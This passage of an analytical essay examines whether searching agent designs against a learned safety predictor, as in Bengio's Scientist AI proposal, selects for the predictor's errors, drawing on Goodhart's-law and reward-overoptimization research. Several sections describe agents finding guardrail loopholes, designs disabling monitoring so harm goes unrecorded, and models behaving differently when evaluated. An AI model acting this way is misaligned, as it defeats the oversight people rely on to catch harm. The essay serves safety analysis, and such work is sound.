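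A random sample of 1,000 designs would include about one from the faulty group. Testing only top-scoring designs would reveal the problem much sooner, since about ten in every hundred would fail. But to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was as low as 0.1 per cent, developers would need to test about 3,000 top-scoring designs and see no failures. They could not run that test by building the agents, because a failure might be catastrophic.

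Demski thinks calibrated learning deals with selection on noise better than Bayesian reasoning does, because a predictor that keeps seeing its estimates turn out too high will learn to lower them. But it has to see enough of these errors, and Demski notes that extreme values it has rarely seen remain a concern. *AISC team report*, by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, adds that the best-looking actions usually lie outside the region where designers have plenty of data about true value. Outside that region, the predictor has to rely on its prior, so an error in the prior does the most harm among the designs that developers are most likely to choose.

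### What more computing power would fix

Bengio and colleagues reply to doubts about approximation that their accuracy claims assume enough data and computation. In the meantime, the predictor can average over more explanations before it answers, and the surrounding code can keep a safety margin and withhold answers when uncertainty is large. Bengio adds in his post that the network can continue training on a hard question when someone asks it, much as the Go program AlphaGo refined its first guess by searching ahead. Developers could then devote most of their computing power to the few designs with the highest scores, where errors matter most.

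This works well against approximation errors, including those that spoil calibration at the top of the ranking. It does not correct a wrong prior or reveal a hazard missing from the data. More computing power brings the network closer to the ideal posterior, so if that posterior overrates a design, a better network will reproduce the error more closely.

Even for approximation errors, β has to fall faster than the search grows. Developers would need a β of about one in a billion to keep the chance of any exception among ten million designs below 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to quantify how the error depends on computing power. Any extra computing power that reduced the error would also let developers score more designs.

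## When does more searching make the choice worse?

A longer search can give developers a safer agent and still leave those who believe the predictor's score more disappointed. In the main example, the winner of a search through 10 designs has an average true safety of 1.09, and the winner among 1,000 averages 2.29. The average overestimate of the winner's safety also grows by 1.20.

A longer search does harm only if it leads developers to build a less safe design than they would have built after a shorter search. Shrinking every score by the same proportion does not prevent this, because developers still build the same design.

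### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, all of which could affect a search for a safe design.

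Regressional Goodhart is essentially the optimizer's curse. An example is when developers choose between two equally safe revisions of an agent and build the one that the predictor happens to overrate.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches designs for which the usual relationship between score and safety no longer holds. Suppose that, among agents built so far, those that ask people for permission more often have caused less harm. The predictor learns this pattern and gives its top score to a design that asks 5,000 times a day. Nobody can read that many requests, so people approve them all. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit.

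Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, careful teams may write long safety documents and also build safe agents, so document length predicts safety. But adding 200 pages to raise a design's score would not change the agent.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as an untrusted AI system that supplies the candidate designs and knows how the predictor will score them.

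Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional form is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it, whereas the extremal form involves a sharp change that is harder to anticipate. The regressional form leads only to disappointment when errors are normal, but it can also do harm when they have heavier tails.

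### Two ways to reach a high score

A design's score of 8 can come from true safety, error or a mixture of the two. In the main example, where both are normally distributed, a true safety of 4 with an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as a true safety of 0 with an error of 8. Under a normal curve, one very extreme value is much rarer than two moderately extreme ones together, so a higher score still indicates a safer design.

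If the errors are heavy-tailed, the highest scores go mostly to ordinary designs with huge errors. Heavy-tailed means that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. For instance, the density of large errors might follow a power law, falling as 1/x⁴. An error of 8 is then only 16 times rarer than an error of 4, while a true safety of 4 is still about 3,000 times rarer than the average true safety of 0. A score of 8 is therefore nearly 190 times as likely to come from average safety and an error of 8 as from a true safety of 4 and an error of 4.

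In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculated the correlation between a measure and a goal among the top fraction of candidates by that measure, assuming that the measure's error was independent of the goal. With normally distributed errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as that fraction shrinks. If the errors are a fifth as large as the real differences between designs, their rule of thumb implies that developers could narrow the field to about the top four designs in a million before the correlation became weak.

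With power-law errors, the correlation between score and true safety can turn negative among the designs that pass. Suppose true safety lies between 0 and 1, the density of errors falls as 1/x⁴, and developers keep designs that score at least 10. A design with a true safety of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors above 10 average 15, so its average score is 15 if it passes. A design with a true safety of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors above 9 average 13.5, so its average score is 14.5 if it passes. The less safe designs that pass tend to score higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that as selection tightens in such a case, the expected value of the goal rises, then drops sharply, and returns to what it would be without selection.

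The point at which more searching makes the choice worse can vary enormously. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared two cases with the same power law for the errors and the same ratio of error to real differences, 1 to 256. When the goal had a fixed upper limit, selection became counterproductive at around the top one in 256. When the goal had a moderately heavy tail, this happened at about the top one in four million. If the goal's tail was heavier than the error's, the measure remained an excellent guide at every level of selection. Developers therefore can't work out how far they can search just from how well scores track safety overall.

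### When selection gains nothing

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general results. In one of their models, people accept candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. The expected true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates under these conditions:

- The error and the true value are independent, and the true value has a finite mean.
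- The error is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors add up to a huge total, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of the true value is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a linear factor. Formally, t^p × P(value > t) / P(error > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

They call this outcome catastrophic, but in this model the word means only that extreme selection does no better than picking at random. They also proved that the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of the true value and has a tail lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution does.

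If the predictor's errors are independent of the designs' true safety, the expected safety of the chosen design is at least that of a design picked at random. This holds for any error distribution, because a safer design is at least as likely as a less safe one to have an estimate above a given threshold or the highest estimate in a batch. If the errors are heavy-tailed, however, a longer search can lose the safety gained by a shorter one.

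### Errors that depend on safety

This floor disappears if dangerous designs are more likely than safe ones to have large positive errors in their safety estimates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

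They also simulated a simple recommendation system whose developers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings of the system, estimated and actual user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had an actual satisfaction of 56,539 on their scale, but the setting with the highest estimate had 986. They consider this suggestive but not compelling evidence about real systems.

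Even when errors have light tails, more searching may stop improving the choice if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal, and the measure is exact except for candidates within one standard deviation of the average, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. A very high score then nearly always comes from a mediocre candidate with a large error. They say the expected true value tends to 0 as the score rises, but it actually tends to 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, because candidates there need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. With either limit, higher scores eventually bring almost no gain in expected true value.

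Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence between a goal and the error in measuring it. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, pushing the measure higher still improves the goal, even if goal and error are correlated. Their formula also shows that this can reverse when the error varies more. For example, if errors have twice the standard deviation of true safety and a correlation of −0.75 with it, a design that scores one point higher is, on average, a quarter of a point less safe. Each additional design that developers score then lowers the expected safety of the one they choose.

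In another example, with dependent power-law errors, a lighter error tail makes the goal collapse faster. So heavier tails are not always worse, and it also matters which designs get the large errors.

### One dangerous design in 10,000

A small change to the main example shows this. Suppose one design in 10,000 has a true safety of −10 but a score of +10, and all the others are unchanged. On the log-odds scale used earlier, this design is almost certain to cause serious harm, but its score implies a chance of about five in a million. The gap between ordinary and dangerous designs fits Worley's (2019) view in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that attempts to align very capable AI will tend to end in either success or catastrophe, with little in between.

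An ordinary design scores above 10 less than once in a trillion times, so a dangerous design wins any search that includes one. The chance that a batch of N designs contains none is 0.9999^N. For 1,000 designs this is 0.905, and the winner is then an ordinary design with an average true safety of 2.29. Otherwise the winner's true safety is −10. The expected true safety of the winner is therefore

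0.905 × 2.29 + 0.095 × (−10) = 2.07 − 0.95 = 1.12

The table repeats the calculation for other search sizes. The last column converts true safety into the chance of serious harm before averaging.

| Designs scored (N) | Chance that a dangerous design wins | Average true safety if an ordinary design wins | Expected true safety of the winner | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.08 | 5% |
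| 100 | 1.0% | 1.77 | 1.66 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.29 | 1.12 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 2.72 | −5.32 | 64% |

Expected safety eventually falls because each additional design scored adds less benefit but the same risk. At 100 designs, scoring one more raises the expected safety of an ordinary winner by about 0.0025. The added design also has a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous, which would lower the winner's safety from 1.77 to −10, for an expected loss of about 0.0012. At 1,000 designs, the benefit of one more is only 0.0002, but the expected loss is still 0.0012. The benefit and the loss balance at about 200 designs, where expected safety peaks at 1.71. Beyond about 2,200 designs, developers would do better on average by picking a design at random.

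If developers care about the chance of serious harm instead of average log-odds, they should stop even earlier, at around 70 designs. Later improvements reduce that chance only slightly, because it is already down to a few per cent.

Making the predictor more accurate on ordinary designs hardly helps. If it made no errors on them, the turning point would move only from about 200 designs to about 250. Making dangerous designs rarer helps much more. If one design in a million were dangerous, the turning point would be at about 13,000 designs.

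The result depends on dangerous designs tending to get high scores, whether or not the danger causes those scores. If the rare error of +20 instead affected designs regardless of their safety, the expected true safety of the winner would be 2.07 at 1,000 designs and a little over 1 at 10,000. Searching 10,000 designs would still be worse than searching 1,000, but it would not be worse than picking at random.

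Developers who knew about this group could reject any score near 10 as implausibly high, but only because the dangerous designs in this example score so far above the rest. A dangerous design that scored 5 would look like a normal winner of a search through 1,000 designs and would still beat the other 999 about four times in five.

A team might not notice the problem from its own experience either. A search through up to about 6,900 designs is more likely than not to end with an ordinary winner, and ordinary winners get safer as the search grows. A team that ran a few searches through 1,000 designs might well see only improvement.

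### Other curves are possible

When a measure is flawed, more searching can improve the choice at first and then make it worse, but this pattern is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it depends on how the measure's error relates to the candidates that selection favours.

Best-of-N draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that as N increases, true quality can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. They say the curve has at most one turning point under their conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations suggest that with log-normal errors, true quality could rise, fall and rise again, but they warn that these numerical results may be unreliable.

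The rise and fall occurs in practice. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it when language models use best-of-N on mathematics problems. Theory also suggests that some search can be useful even when unlimited search would be disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a flawed measure causes a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some flawed measures still lead to better results than the status quo, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law.

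### Evidence about the tails

Nobody has measured the tail of a predictor's errors on designs for advanced agents, because no such predictor exists and hardly any of the designs have been built. The closest evidence comes from reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on the model-written text. The distribution of the larger model's scores on random text was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found no enormous scores.

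This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors, and they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Their favourable theorem also requires independence, which they think real reward models violate. They suggest this violation is why other experimenters have seen quality decline under heavy selection even though the reward models appear to have light tails.

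Whether the predictor's errors can have a heavy tail also depends on the scale of its estimates. If the estimates are probabilities, no error can be larger than 1, so the errors cannot have a heavy tail. But converting log-odds to probabilities does not change the order of the designs, so a dangerous design that ranks first on one scale still ranks first on the other. Developers therefore cannot use the bound on errors to determine how safe the highest-scoring designs are, which is what they need to know.

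### Why typical designs make a poor test

As in the earlier calibration example, a test on randomly chosen designs can easily miss a rare fault. A sample of 1,000 designs has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. Including the dangerous designs lowers the correlation between score and true safety only from 0.71 to 0.69.

Such a test weights designs by how common they are, but a search favours those likely to score highest, so picking the best of N can make a type of design up to N times as likely to be built as a random draw would. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study this effect in language models. They prove that even when a reward model has a small average squared error on typical answers, the usual measure of its quality, best-of-N can give worse results once N passes a critical threshold, because of errors on rare answers.

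Random sampling also assumes that the test designs come from the same source as the designs in the search. Developers are more likely to test the predictor on familiar agents, because they know how safe those are. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial signs of quality can dominate an evaluator's score when outputs are unlike those in its training data. An agent can also change its operating conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that tests on a fixed dataset cannot detect these changes, because the changes begin only at deployment.

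*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers should limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI, because they cannot know in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. Predicting that point would require knowing how likely very large differences between the true goal and the measure are, and nobody can know this without a mathematical definition of the goal, which nobody can write. The paper considers it a plausible default that strong optimization will eventually do harm, because a measure of something as complex as human preferences leaves many ways for errors to grow.

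The results behind this default cover only particular families of distributions, so the default is a judgement rather than a theorem. Developers can measure a predictor's errors without a formula for the goal by comparing its scores with outcomes, and Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the best N from such comparisons. Making these comparisons takes little effort for a language model's answers to mathematics problems, but for agent designs it might require building the agents that the predictor was supposed to screen.

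## What if the search finds designs that fit the predictor's blind spots?

Best-of-N draws its candidates from a fixed source, so the predictor's scores affect only which one developers build. In a real project, the scores would probably also affect what developers tried next, because they would revise a design, score it again and keep the changes that raised its score. This search can find predictor errors that random sampling would almost never find.

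Suppose a design's description includes 1,000 details that make no difference to safety, such as the order of its modules or the names of its settings. Each detail has two options, one that raises the predictor's log-odds score by 0.01 and one that lowers it by 0.01. If developers pick the options at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the total error has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The predictor would typically estimate a true 10 per cent risk of serious harm at between 7.5 and 13 per cent. Even the luckiest of a million random versions would have an error of only about 1.5.

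Developers who instead change one detail at a time, keeping each change that raises the score, end up with the favourable option for every detail and an error of +10 after scoring 1,001 versions. The predictor's estimate of the 10 per cent risk is now about five in a million, although no single change moved the score by more than 0.02. If developers can compute the gradient, which shows how the score responds to small changes in all the details at once, they can find the same version almost immediately. The number of designs scored is therefore a poor guide to how much error a directed search can pick up.

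An adversarial example is an input altered so that a neural network gets it wrong. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. One common explanation for why such slight changes work is that many tiny sensitivities add up when they all push the same way. Developers who sincerely want a safer design follow the same steps when they use the score to find one, even though the word "adversarial" suggests an attacker and adversarial Goodhart does involve a party with its own aims. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, list a version of this among their open problems: how to ensure that an agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

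Releasing only pass or fail results instead of scores would slow such a search but not stop it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent might find a loophole by learning from the guardrail's past rejections.

The same problem affects the pairing of a free generator with a neutral estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this pairing to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. Those systems work because the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whatever the prover submits. A neural estimator offers no such assurance, because its accuracy guarantee covers only queries typical of its use, and a generator that learned from the estimator's approval could drift away from those.

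### Good behaviour wherever the predictor can picture it

An agent's safety depends on what it would do in situations that have not yet arisen. The predictor has to model those situations to score a design, and it will leave some out. The search then favours designs that behave well in the situations the predictor includes, regardless of how they behave in the others.

Developers can produce such a design just by diligently fixing problems. Suppose the predictor identifies a situation in which a design would cause harm, and developers add a rule for it. They repeat this until the predictor identifies no more harmful situations. The design now has a rule for every harmful situation the predictor can identify, but it may behave no better in other situations than it did at the start. Bengio criticises AI companies for a slower version of this patching.

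Suppose the predictor covers 99 per cent of the situations an agent will face, and its estimates extrapolate from those to the rest. A cautious design would cause harm in 0.2 per cent of both the covered and the uncovered situations. A heavily patched design would cause harm in 0.01 per cent of the covered situations and in half of the uncovered ones. The predictor would rate the patched design 20 times safer, but that design would cause harm in 0.51 per cent of situations overall, making it about two and a half times as dangerous as the cautious one.

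The missing situations may well be the later ones, after the agent has changed its surroundings. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models predict whether an agent's recorded actions would break safety rules. A model could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many of the risky actions, because most actions were harmless. Predictions also got much worse further ahead, even though the models predicted at most six actions ahead. These were ordinary language models, and a predictor trained as Bengio proposes might do better. But it would have to predict much further ahead, and it might have to anticipate an agent that could think of plans the predictor could not.

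Evidence suggests that some AI systems behave well only in certain circumstances. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. An agent that exists only as a description cannot detect a test, but a search could still favour a design that turns harmful under some condition, such as gaining control of its own servers, if the predictor's estimate does not account for that condition.

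### Harm that occurs and harm that someone records

The predictor can also have a blind spot about what the question means. In an example from Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper, two theories differ only in what the variable labelled "harm" means. In one theory it is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other it is 1 when the recording process registers harm. As long as the recording process works, the theories make identical predictions, so more data cannot change their relative probabilities.

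If the recording process fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose the theory about records and the theory about real harm start out equally probable, and then harm occurs but the record shows none. Suppose this record had a 90 per cent chance under the theory about records and a 1 per cent chance under the theory about real harm. Bayes' rule cuts the probability of the theory about real harm from 50 per cent to 1.1 per cent. A second failure of the same kind cuts it to about 0.012 per cent. The predictor has updated correctly both times, but it now mostly predicts what will be recorded.

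For most designs this makes no difference, because the record matches the harm they cause. The exception is a design that would disable the monitoring and then cause harm. Its chance of harm is 100 per cent according to one theory and zero according to the other. While the theories are equally probable, the predictor estimates a 50 per cent chance of harm, and developers reject the design. After two recording failures, the estimate is 0.012 per cent, and the design ranks as safer than one that leaves the monitoring alone and has a real risk of 0.1 per cent. A long search is more likely to include a design that disables the monitoring in this way, and the score then ranks that design first.

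The 2024 paper suggests that a predictor that considers both theories could use pessimistic bounds to treat a first act of tampering as harmful. The later Scientist AI design offers a different protection. Its training data distinguish "a source reported X" from "X is true", so developers can ask about harm itself instead of reports of harm. That should help with written claims, such as a statement in an incident log that nothing went wrong. But direct measurements enter the data as facts, and a design might interfere with the instruments.

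Bengio and colleagues argue that the word "harm" would keep its ordinary meaning because that meaning has to account for many kinds of evidence at once, including measurements, paraphrases and reports from different people. This is reasonable to expect but not proven. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. He replied that he could not completely rule out a drift in the meaning of unobserved variables, and suggested designing tests for it.

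### The 2026 safety theorem

The safety theorem in the 2026 LawZero paper addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers.

Training involves chance, for example in the network's starting weights and the order of the data, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. The theorem sorts these into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior. It then states that

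P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C × R. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is the average of these shares across all the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a million.

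The hard part is showing that C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated false judgments of "safe". In the 2025 talk, Bengio compared this to the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough, and a player has to find such a move 100 times, random play succeeds with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The same reasoning applies to the 10,000 wrong approvals in the earlier chatbot example.

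The theorem does not require these errors to be independent, but the tiny probability in the chatbot example depends on their independence. Suppose one predictor in a million within a loss band was wrong about how gradual influence can harm people, and approved all 10,000 messages for that reason. R would then be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic error of this kind would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it would tend to conflict with the predictor's other answers, and training penalises inconsistency.

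The case for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. To reliably produce a very rare kind of predictor, training would need some signal that it was getting closer, and it has no such signal for dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if they share a feature that it favours for other reasons.

In practice, nobody can compute C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. This test could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not confirm the claim. They also need to assume that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use, since the risks from many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable one.

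### From training a predictor to searching with one

The theorem is about how the predictor is created. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the result, lists one-off honest mistakes and agents built on the predictor among the things the theorem does not cover. We therefore have to infer whether the argument extends to a search for agent designs, and there are good reasons to think it does not.

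With the numbers from the chatbot example, a search would cover 10,000 dangerous designs, and the predictor would have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly passing each one. The chance that it wrongly passes at least one is 1 − 0.99^10,000, which is within about 2 in 10^44 of certainty. Developers would build a wrongly passed design if it outscored the safe ones, or if the search had found no safe ones. Harm in the search may therefore need only one error, whereas harm in the chatbot example needs all 10,000. As a result, additional queries make harm more likely in the search but less likely in the chatbot example.

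The theorem would still be true if its definition of use included building whatever design the search selected. But nearly every predictor with ordinary mistakes might then count as dangerous. R would be close to 1, and the theorem would only limit the chance of getting a dangerous predictor to at most about 100 per cent.

A design search also has a signal that training lacks, because each score shows how close a design is to approval. Developers can therefore unknowingly move towards designs that the predictor wrongly approves. This can happen even if the predictor's training meets every condition of the theorem, because the search changes only the designs.

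Auditing the scaffold's criteria would not reveal the problem, which comes from errors in the predictions. An auditor would probably approve the rule "choose the design with the lowest predicted harm".

Developers could recover some of the theorem's protection by keeping the predictor as a guardrail while the agent runs. Harm might then require a separate false approval for each critical action. If the agent needed ten false approvals, each with an independent 1 per cent chance, it would get all ten with probability 10^−20. But the predictor has already overestimated this agent's safety, and the same error could distort its assessments of the agent's actions. If that raised the chance of each false approval to 80 per cent, the agent would get all ten about 11 per cent of the time.

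### One model as both agent and guardrail

Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that if developers train an agent and its guardrail separately and the agent is much smarter, it could find inputs that the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find prompts that bypass a chatbot's safety training. He called a completely adversarial contest between the two "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposes using one neural network for both roles, which would estimate the probability of actions as the agent and the probability of harm as the guardrail. Developers control both parts, so they can train the agent not to over-optimise where the guardrail is uncertain.

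This is a good answer to the problem of a separately trained opponent, because the agent is no longer more intelligent than its guardrail and nothing in training rewards it for defeating the guardrail. It also improves on Bengio's position in the 2025 talk, where he said that developers would have to design agents not to exploit the guardrail and that he had plans for this.

It does not deal with errors that the two roles share. If the network wrongly gives a low probability to some route to harm, it may propose an action that takes that route and then approve the action for the same reason, so the approval is not an independent check. The agent and guardrail are not competing, but choosing the action with the best score still favours overrated actions, because the optimizer's curse arises from choosing among estimates that contain errors.

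The reply also applies only to an agent made from the predictor. A team that asks the predictor to rank 10,000 descriptions of other agents is not using one model as both predictor and agent. Even if the same network wrote all the descriptions, the team would still be selecting on the predictor's errors.

Bengio's other safeguard is for the network to estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This works only for errors that the uncertainty estimate detects. If the network badly overrates the safety of 100 designs in a search and the uncertainty estimate catches 95, the network is confident in its wrong estimates for the other five, which are likely to be near the top of the list. Bengio says his guarantees do not depend on the uncertainty estimate, but they do depend on the same rarity argument as the theorem.

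In the same interview, Wiblin questioned Anthropic's use of its model Mythos to monitor Mythos, and said that even a less intelligent monitor would have the advantage of being independent. Bengio agreed completely, adding that a monitor might deceive people to serve hidden goals. An honest network would remove that reason for wanting independence, but if one network filled both roles, its honest mistakes would still affect both. *AI Safety* (2026), which places the Scientist AI within a wider set of safeguards, says that varied and partly independent controls can supplement the predictor's assessments.

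Tests on current language models provide some indirect evidence. In most of their tests, Zhao and colleagues used the same model as agent and predictor. When the predictor blocked an action, the agent revised it and the predictor checked it again, in effect a small search against the guardrail. On office-style digital tasks, this improved compliance with safety rules for all four models, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20 to 33 per cent for one model but fell for the other three. When Zhao and colleagues paired one agent with a different model as predictor on the digital tasks, compliance again improved, but the agent completed fewer tasks. None of these models had the joint training that Bengio proposes, so the results do not test whether that training would keep an agent away from the guardrail's errors.

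## What has been measured when people search against a learned evaluator?

No published experiment appears to have scored many agent designs with a safety predictor of the kind Bengio wants to build, built the winner and compared its behaviour with its score, as the proposal requires. But researchers have searched against other learned evaluators and then checked the winners. The candidates in these studies include chatbot answers, proteins, coding agents and training methods meant to make models safer. A bad winner did little damage in each of these studies, so the researchers could safely test how good it was.

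### A reward model in place of the truth

The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which tested how far people can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold score of each one. In a search for agent designs, the proxy score corresponds to the predictor's safety score and the gold score to true safety.

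They measured the amount of search by how far it shifts the distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, with the average taken over the new distribution. For best-of-N it has an exact formula. Let u be a candidate's rank in the base distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a random candidate, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of N candidates, the density of u is N × u^(N−1), so the average logarithm of the ratio is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u for the winner is −1/N, which gives

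KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula depends only on N. It tells developers how hard they have selected, whatever the evaluator measures and however good it is.

Gao and his co-authors found that the gold score followed simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The average unselected answer scores 0. The coefficient α describes the initial gain from searching, and β how quickly that gain falls away. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The next table shows what this would mean if the peak came at 100 candidates.

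| Candidates (N) | KL divergence | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 22% |

The decline is slow because d grows slowly with N, and the whole gain would disappear only at about five million candidates. By contrast, in the earlier example with one dangerous design in 10,000, expected safety was far below that of a random design by the time developers had scored 10,000 designs. Gao and colleagues measured the average quality of text answers, which one very bad answer barely changes. The slow decline they found is therefore weak evidence about a search in which a single bad choice could be disastrous.

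Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The prediction relied on gold scores from the smaller searches, so it does not necessarily contradict the view of Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization starts to do harm. Developers who had only the proxy would have seen its score keep rising, roughly in a straight line with d, while the gold score fell.

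The fall is also evidence against the simplest model of the curse. If safety and error are independent and normally distributed, as in the main example, the winner's expected safety rises nearly in proportion to d and never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise contributes to the fall. They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, because stronger selection favours answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

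### Better evaluators and stronger searches

As the proxies' parameter count grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked at a higher level. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same accuracy on fresh comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whether that accuracy came from size or from data.

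Improving the model that wrote the answers made less difference. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the answers started out better and gained less from selection. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, but if the same were true of agent designs, a more capable generator would not by itself make the winner's score more trustworthy.

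Reinforcement learning is closer than best-of-N to a project in which developers repeatedly revise a design, because each step starts from the result of the last. For the same improvement, it moved much further from the original distribution, as measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare search methods, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. In this experiment, reinforcement learning did no more harm than random sampling, although directed search can in principle find errors that sampling would miss.

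They also worked out how much new labels might help. Suppose developers pause reinforcement learning k times to collect new labels and retrain the proxy. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add together, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. This recovers some of the loss from extremal Goodhart but none of the loss from ordinary noise. For an agent design, getting a new label might require building the agent.

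The gold model is the weakest part of the comparison. It came from the same family of networks as the proxies, so they may share some mistakes, which the experiment cannot detect because it treats the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues also point out that their set-up leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Their models were also not capable enough to manipulate the evaluator deliberately.

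Mathematics problems avoid the first difficulty because their answers are right or wrong regardless of how a reward model scores them. *From Curiosity to Caution* found the same rise and fall on mathematics problems in 2026.

### Designs that people could test

Biologists and engineers often train a surrogate, a model that predicts a property of a design, and then search for designs with high predicted values. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of test problems of this kind. A search program gets a fixed set of designs with known values and must propose better ones without new measurements. The designs include DNA sequences, superconducting materials and robot bodies.

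Plain gradient ascent, which changes a design step by step to raise the surrogate's estimate, gave very uneven results. It found short DNA sequences far better than any in the data, but its best design for the body of a four-legged robot was worse than the best one it had been given. On some of these problems, including superconductors, the scores treated as the truth also come from a learned model.

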